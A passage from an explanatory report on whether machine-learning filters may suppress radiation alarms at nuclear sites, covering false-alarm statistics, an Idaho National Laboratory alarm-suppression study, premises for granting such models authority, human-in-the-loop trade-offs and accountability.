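| Keeps 90% of real alarms | 21 | One every 5 years | 7.9% |

The crew would notice a great improvement with either filter but could hardly tell which one they had, because both let through about 23 alarms a year. Over ten years, the better filter would let through about 20 real alarms and the worse one about 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The licensee can tell the filters apart only by checking the alarms they suppressed.

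Cybersecurity teams face a similar choice when they filter alerts from their detection software. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of such filters, describes the aim as removing as many alerts as possible while keeping the miss rate tolerable, typically under 2%. At 2%, a filter at the forty-monitor site would silence a real alarm about once every 25 years. The calculation that gave 299 events for a 99% claim gives 149 for a claim that the filter keeps 98% of real alarms. At two real events a year, collecting 149 without a miss would take about 75 years.

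Even the worse filter may be better than raising the alarm threshold. Raising it from 43 to 48 counts also removes about 90% of the false alarms from random scatter, but it keeps only about 79% of the alarms from 50-count events. A filter that keeps 90% would do better, if that figure holds for the events that matter.

An average detection rate can hide which crews bear the risk. If half of the real releases happen in clean air and half in dusty air, a filter that keeps all the alarms for clean-air releases and 80% of those for dusty-air releases still keeps 90% overall. All the missed releases would then happen in dusty air, where crews scrape and sweep.

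### Hiding expected alarms in a control room

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, commissioned the Norwegian institute IFE to test learned alarm suppression as a way to reduce alarm overload. When a reactor shuts down suddenly, operators in an older control room might face 20 to 30 alarms spread over several boards, while a new digital system can put 150 to 200 on one screen. Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020), in *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, wanted to hide the alarms that operators would expect in the plant's current state, so that the unexpected ones stood out.

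Engineers can already draw up lists of expected alarms by hand, but this takes a lot of work. Langstrand and colleagues tried to learn them from 20 runs of a reactor simulator:

1. They recorded 655 measurements of the plant, such as pressures and temperatures, together with the state of 751 alarms.
2. They trained a neural network to predict from ten seconds of measurements which alarms should be on.
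3. A program subtracted each prediction from the actual state of the alarm, with 1 for on and 0 for off.
4. If the difference exceeded 0.8, the program marked the alarm as unexpected. An alarm that was on with a prediction of 0.95 counted as expected, and one with a prediction of 0.1 as unexpected.

During a normal shutdown, the filter failed to recognise six expected alarms and left them on the display. Two equipment faults then produced three more alarms, all of which the filter correctly marked as unexpected. When the team simulated a break in a steam pipe, the number of alarms rose from 41 to 89, and the filter marked almost all the new ones as unexpected.

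The most impressive result came from a small leak of reactor coolant, which produced 105 alarms. The filter marked 36 of them as unexpected, including only seven of the first 50, and those seven pointed to the cause. The first alarm came from a radiation monitor, and the filter marked it as unexpected.

Two former licensed operators of the plant that the simulator represents then reviewed the work. When asked whether the filter had suppressed the right alarms and let the right ones through, they would not say, because the report lacked the detail to judge. One comment was that 89 alarms after the steam break would still not point quickly to the cause. Another was that, during the coolant leak, an operator would be watching the pressure and water level fall and would act on those, not on the alarm screen. A third was to leave the normal alarm display alone and put the filter's output on a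 separate monitor. The filter would then be advisory and would no longer silence alarms.

The test supports the claim that a network can learn which alarms usually occur together, but it is weak evidence that silencing alarms is safe. If each of the four inserted faults counts as one test, four successes out of four show with 95% confidence only that the filter would reveal at least 47% of such faults. The pandemic and problems with simulator access also prevented a planned comparison between the network and a filter built by human experts.

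*Practical alarm filtering* describes an older alternative from the same laboratory, a system that used expert rules instead of training data. Its developers installed it first at a pressurised water reactor and then at a chemical processing facility, where it cut alarm messages by 90%. That figure doesn't measure how many of the removed messages were useful, but it shows that a large reduction doesn't require a neural network.

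Accuracy can be just as misleading. In an earlier *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, from the first year of the Idaho project, Langstrand, Nguyen and McDonald (2019) estimated that about three-quarters of their data contained no active alarm. A network could therefore score well by always predicting "off", so they gave the rarer examples extra weight and did not judge the network by accuracy. At the forty-monitor site, a filter that silenced every alarm would be right 99% of the time.

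Two differences limit how far this work applies to a dismantling site. First, the hidden control-room alarms were mostly true but redundant, because other signals showed the same event, whereas an air alarm may be the only sign of a release. Second, control rooms need filters because people cannot keep up with the alarms. Guards who watch radar screens have the same problem. LWRS Program (2022), the newsletter of the research programme that includes the Idaho project, shows about 100 nuisance alarms from a security radar in ten minutes of light rain. Forty air monitors with four false alarms a week do not overload anyone, so the case for silencing them has to rest on lost work, needless evacuations and declining trust.

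### The argument in five premises

No nuclear regulator appears to have endorsed replacing an operator's judgement of radiation alarms with a model. The argument for doing so needs five premises:

1. The learned alarm does the specific task better than people do.
2. The tests represent this site.
3. Something independent detects the model's failures or limits the harm they do.
4. The site loses nothing else that operator judgement supplied.
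5. A named person or body stays answerable.

If all five hold for a task, the model's verdict on it may replace a person's. The conclusion does not follow if any one fails, although a lower grade of authority may still be justified.

### Better at which task

A network can use the whole energy spectrum and does not get tired or bored. Adelard points out that software always gives the same output for the same input, while people are more likely to make mistakes in complex, frequent or monotonous work. Adelard also accepts that AI may outperform people at some tasks.

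However, no published test compares technicians with a learned air monitor on the same alarms, and a comparison on spectra alone would leave out the extra evidence that technicians collect. Adelard also thinks an AI system is unlikely to beat the existing solution on every input, so a better average could come with worse results for one kind of dust.

Defining the task narrowly answers part of this objection. In the first minute of an alarm, a technician has no swab and no second count, and a network might well do better from the spectrum alone. But nobody is using judgement at that moment, because the workers leave as the procedure requires. A network that silenced the horn would replace the rule "leave first, check afterwards", which never keeps anyone in contaminated air once the monitor has sounded. That rule is much harder to improve on than a technician's guess from a screen. The comparison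 with a technician applies only after the evacuation, and by then the technician has a swab, a fresh filter and a few hours.

### Whether the tests represent the site

Injected signals and silent trials can provide good evidence about a site, but only for the weeks of the trial. Adelard explains that a model tends to perform best on the inputs that were most common in its training data. Its accuracy can therefore fall when the mixture of conditions changes, even if the training data included every condition. Broader training data can make a model more robust but less accurate at first, so developers have to compromise.

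The usual reply is to restrict the network to conditions in which it has passed its tests (its operational design domain) and to use the fixed rule elsewhere. This protects people, but the site can lose most of the benefit. Suppose dusty work causes 80% of the 210 false alarms a year, and the licensee has tested the network only in clean air. The network could then act on only 42 of those alarms and would remove 38, leaving 172. That is a reduction of 18% instead of 90%. To get most of the benefit, the licensee would have to test the network in dusty air too, where it is hardest to make it work reliably.

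### Independent limits on failure

CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on a single layer, however robust. For a learned air alarm, two such layers could be the fixed rule at 40 DAC-hours and a laboratory count of the filter the next day.

Adelard argues that if a simple automatic check could always determine whether the AI was right, the licensee would install the check and leave out the AI. Any independent check must therefore be worse than the AI in some respect.

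A safeguard that is worse than the network in some respects can still be useful if it helps when the network fails. The fixed rule is cruder than the network, but it limits the dose from a release when the network silences the alarm. The laboratory count is more reliable than the network but arrives too late to protect the crew. It can still show the licensee which workers need medical tests and that the filter has failed.

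The licensee would have to count the filter from every silenced alarm, not just a sample, as in the sandbox's weld-inspection case. If a site checked 5% of its silenced air alarms, and the network silenced one real alarm every five years, the site would find one about every 100 years. Counting every filter would mean about 189 a year, or one every two days, which a site laboratory could probably manage.

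Letting the network silence an alarm only when its confidence exceeds 99% would not add an independent layer of protection, because the confidence value comes from the network it is supposed to check. Adelard also warns that such values are at best approximations, which engineers should not treat as probabilities or use to calculate reliability. Calibrating the network, as Roblin and colleagues did, only partly solves this problem.

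### The case against keeping a person in the loop

Many proposals keep a person "in the loop", meaning that someone approves the model's decisions before they take effect. Adelard argues that this does not by itself make a system safe, because supervision works only if the person can tell when to intervene and still has time to reach a safe state. For example, a safety driver in a self-driving car has to notice that the car is driving dangerously and stop it before it hits something. Adelard therefore warns in its route map that a safety case cannot assume operators will intervene, because some errors look the same as correct results.

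Suppose a technician must approve every silencing, using a screen that shows the spectrum and the model's classification, "dust". Without this review, the worse of the two filters would silence a real alarm every five years. In the cockpit experiment described earlier, students noticed 59% of the events that their automated aid failed to report. If the technician caught the same share of errors, the interval would rise to about 12 years. But the students had other gauges to look at. A technician who sees only the spectrum that the model has already misclassified might catch 5%, which would raise the interval to about five years and three months. The review would then add very little protection, and if the horn had to wait for approval, it would also add delay. During a five-minute wait, an unmasked worker in air at a thousand times the plutonium limit would receive about 0.8 mSv.

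Putting a person in the loop may also be unfair. Adelard describes how organisations use people as a "liability sink", to take the blame for errors they had little chance of recognising. It adds that a company may buy AI to work faster or to employ cheaper, less skilled staff, who would be less able to spot the AI's mistakes.

Keeping people involved can also expose them to radiation. To verify an air alarm, a technician has to enter a tent that may be contaminated, so 189 fewer false alarms a year would mean up to 189 fewer entries. According to ONR, Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority makes a similar argument for automated waste sorting, saying it could "remove people from harm".

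### The case for keeping people involved

ONR believes AI could support human specialists rather than replace their knowledge. It expects specialists to help choose the training data, check the system, monitor it in use and override it where necessary. Despite its criticism, Adelard considers keeping a person in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses of AI.

Rare faults, such as a torn filter, a failing pump or a leaking tent, may set off an alarm that contains no plutonium signal. A technician who investigates finds the fault, but if a network has classified the alarm as harmless, nobody goes to look. Even an alarm caused by clean dust shows that the site's dust control is not working. An alarm that is false for plutonium can therefore still be worth investigating, and a network that silences it would remove that information. The site could recover some of it by logging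 silenced alarms and sending a technician when they become more frequent.

ONR also expects a safety case to consider how reliance on AI could affect staff skills, especially where people keep the final decision or must take over when the AI is unavailable. Adelard goes further, saying that operators need to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, to take responsibility for an AI system's output. Besides running drills, a licensee could switch the filter off for one month in twelve. This would give technicians about 16 more false alarms a year to investigate and would show whether the filter's results still matched theirs.

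Public trust also matters. If a technician decides that an alarm was false, the site can show a citizens' group, such as the one at West Valley, the filter count behind the decision. Silencing an alarm without a filter count would be much harder to defend, particularly if a release came to light later. But human spokesmen can also give unsound explanations, as the widely repeated account of disturbed soil at Chernobyl showed. Trust may depend more on evidence than on who made the decision. In the Idaho review, one former operator expected regulators and operators to trust the filter if operators had tested it and found it useful.

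Much of the disagreement is about what role people should have. Someone who watches a model and approves its verdicts adds little, so people are much more useful collecting new evidence after an evacuation. Adelard also suggests reversing the usual roles, so that the operator decides and the AI raises an alert when it disagrees. The operator would still make the final decision. The alert could catch the mistake when a technician dismisses a real alarm as radon, provided that technicians keep checking for themselves instead of relying on it.

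### Who stays answerable

This premise is the easiest to satisfy in law because, as ONR points out, the licensee stays responsible even if its suppliers do some of the work of governing an AI system.

In practice, responsibility can still become unclear. CNSC, ONR and NRC observe that once a machine makes decisions, a person may or may not be responsible for what it does. If a network silences a real alarm at night, the technician on duty, the manager and the supplier could each reasonably hold someone else responsible. The technician never knew about the alarm, the manager may have relied on the supplier's test report, and the supplier may never have seen the dust in that room.

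The licensee can avoid this by naming the person who approves the model's authority, its threshold and the conditions in which it may act. That person needs to see the silenced alarms and the filter counts, and must be able to withdraw the authority the same day. Otherwise they would become another liability sink. Technicians should answer for how well they investigate the alarms they receive, but not for alarms the model silenced.

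### Three monitors compared

The premises lead to different results for different monitors.

| Authority | Air monitor beside plutonium cutting | Exit monitor | Discharge monitor on a stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Yes, once the room is empty | Yes | Yes |
| Add alarms | Yes, if they are few | Yes | Yes |
| Rank alarms | Only once the room is empty | Seldom useful | Yes, if none waits too long |
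| Silence alarms | Not on present evidence | Possibly, after thorough tests | Little to gain |
| Trigger action | Evacuation, alongside the fixed rule | A repeat measurement | Closing a valve, but not reopening it |

At the air monitor, the argument for letting a network silence alarms fails on the first two premises. No published figures show that a network separates plutonium from dust better than the best fixed rule, and conditions in the room change with each job. The third premise could hold if a fixed rule limits the dose. The crew could still benefit from a network that only adds alarms, particularly if it detects plutonium earlier. After an evacuation, a technician could use the network's output to choose which filter to count first, but the decision to send the crew back in should be based on the count.

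An exit monitor is the most promising place for a learned alarm to replace a person's judgement. Radon's decay products can cling to clothing and set off the alarm, and a technician then has to work out whether the person is contaminated. Tests are easy to arrange, since a technician could fix small sealed sources to different parts of a dummy and complete 299 one-minute measurements in about five hours. Every worker who leaves the area provides a new example of normal background. The tests would also have to include contamination mixed with radon, to show that the network can recognise it.

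A second monitor at the site gate has to catch anyone the network wrongly clears, so that monitor should not use the same network. Contamination on a glove or a knee can also show which job is leaking, and the licensee would lose that information if technicians no longer examined the people the network clears. Recording where on the body each signal appeared would preserve most of it.

The benefit for a **discharge monitor** depends on how often it gives false alarms. At the Hanford laboratory that Rishel and Barnett studied, the alpha alarm sounded on only 45 days in five years, often because experiments released radon. A network that silenced those alarms would save little work. Staff could get much the same benefit by comparing each alarm with the experiment schedule, and a model with access to that schedule could suggest the likely cause. Staff usually have time to check the suggestion,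 because filters upstream catch most of the material and a laboratory can analyse what the stack sampler has collected.

The argument for letting the model act on its own is stronger for a drain valve, because contaminated water may leave the site before anyone answers an alarm. If the model closes the valve by mistake, the tank fills and the work may have to stop. Reopening the valve is less urgent, so a technician can sample the water first.
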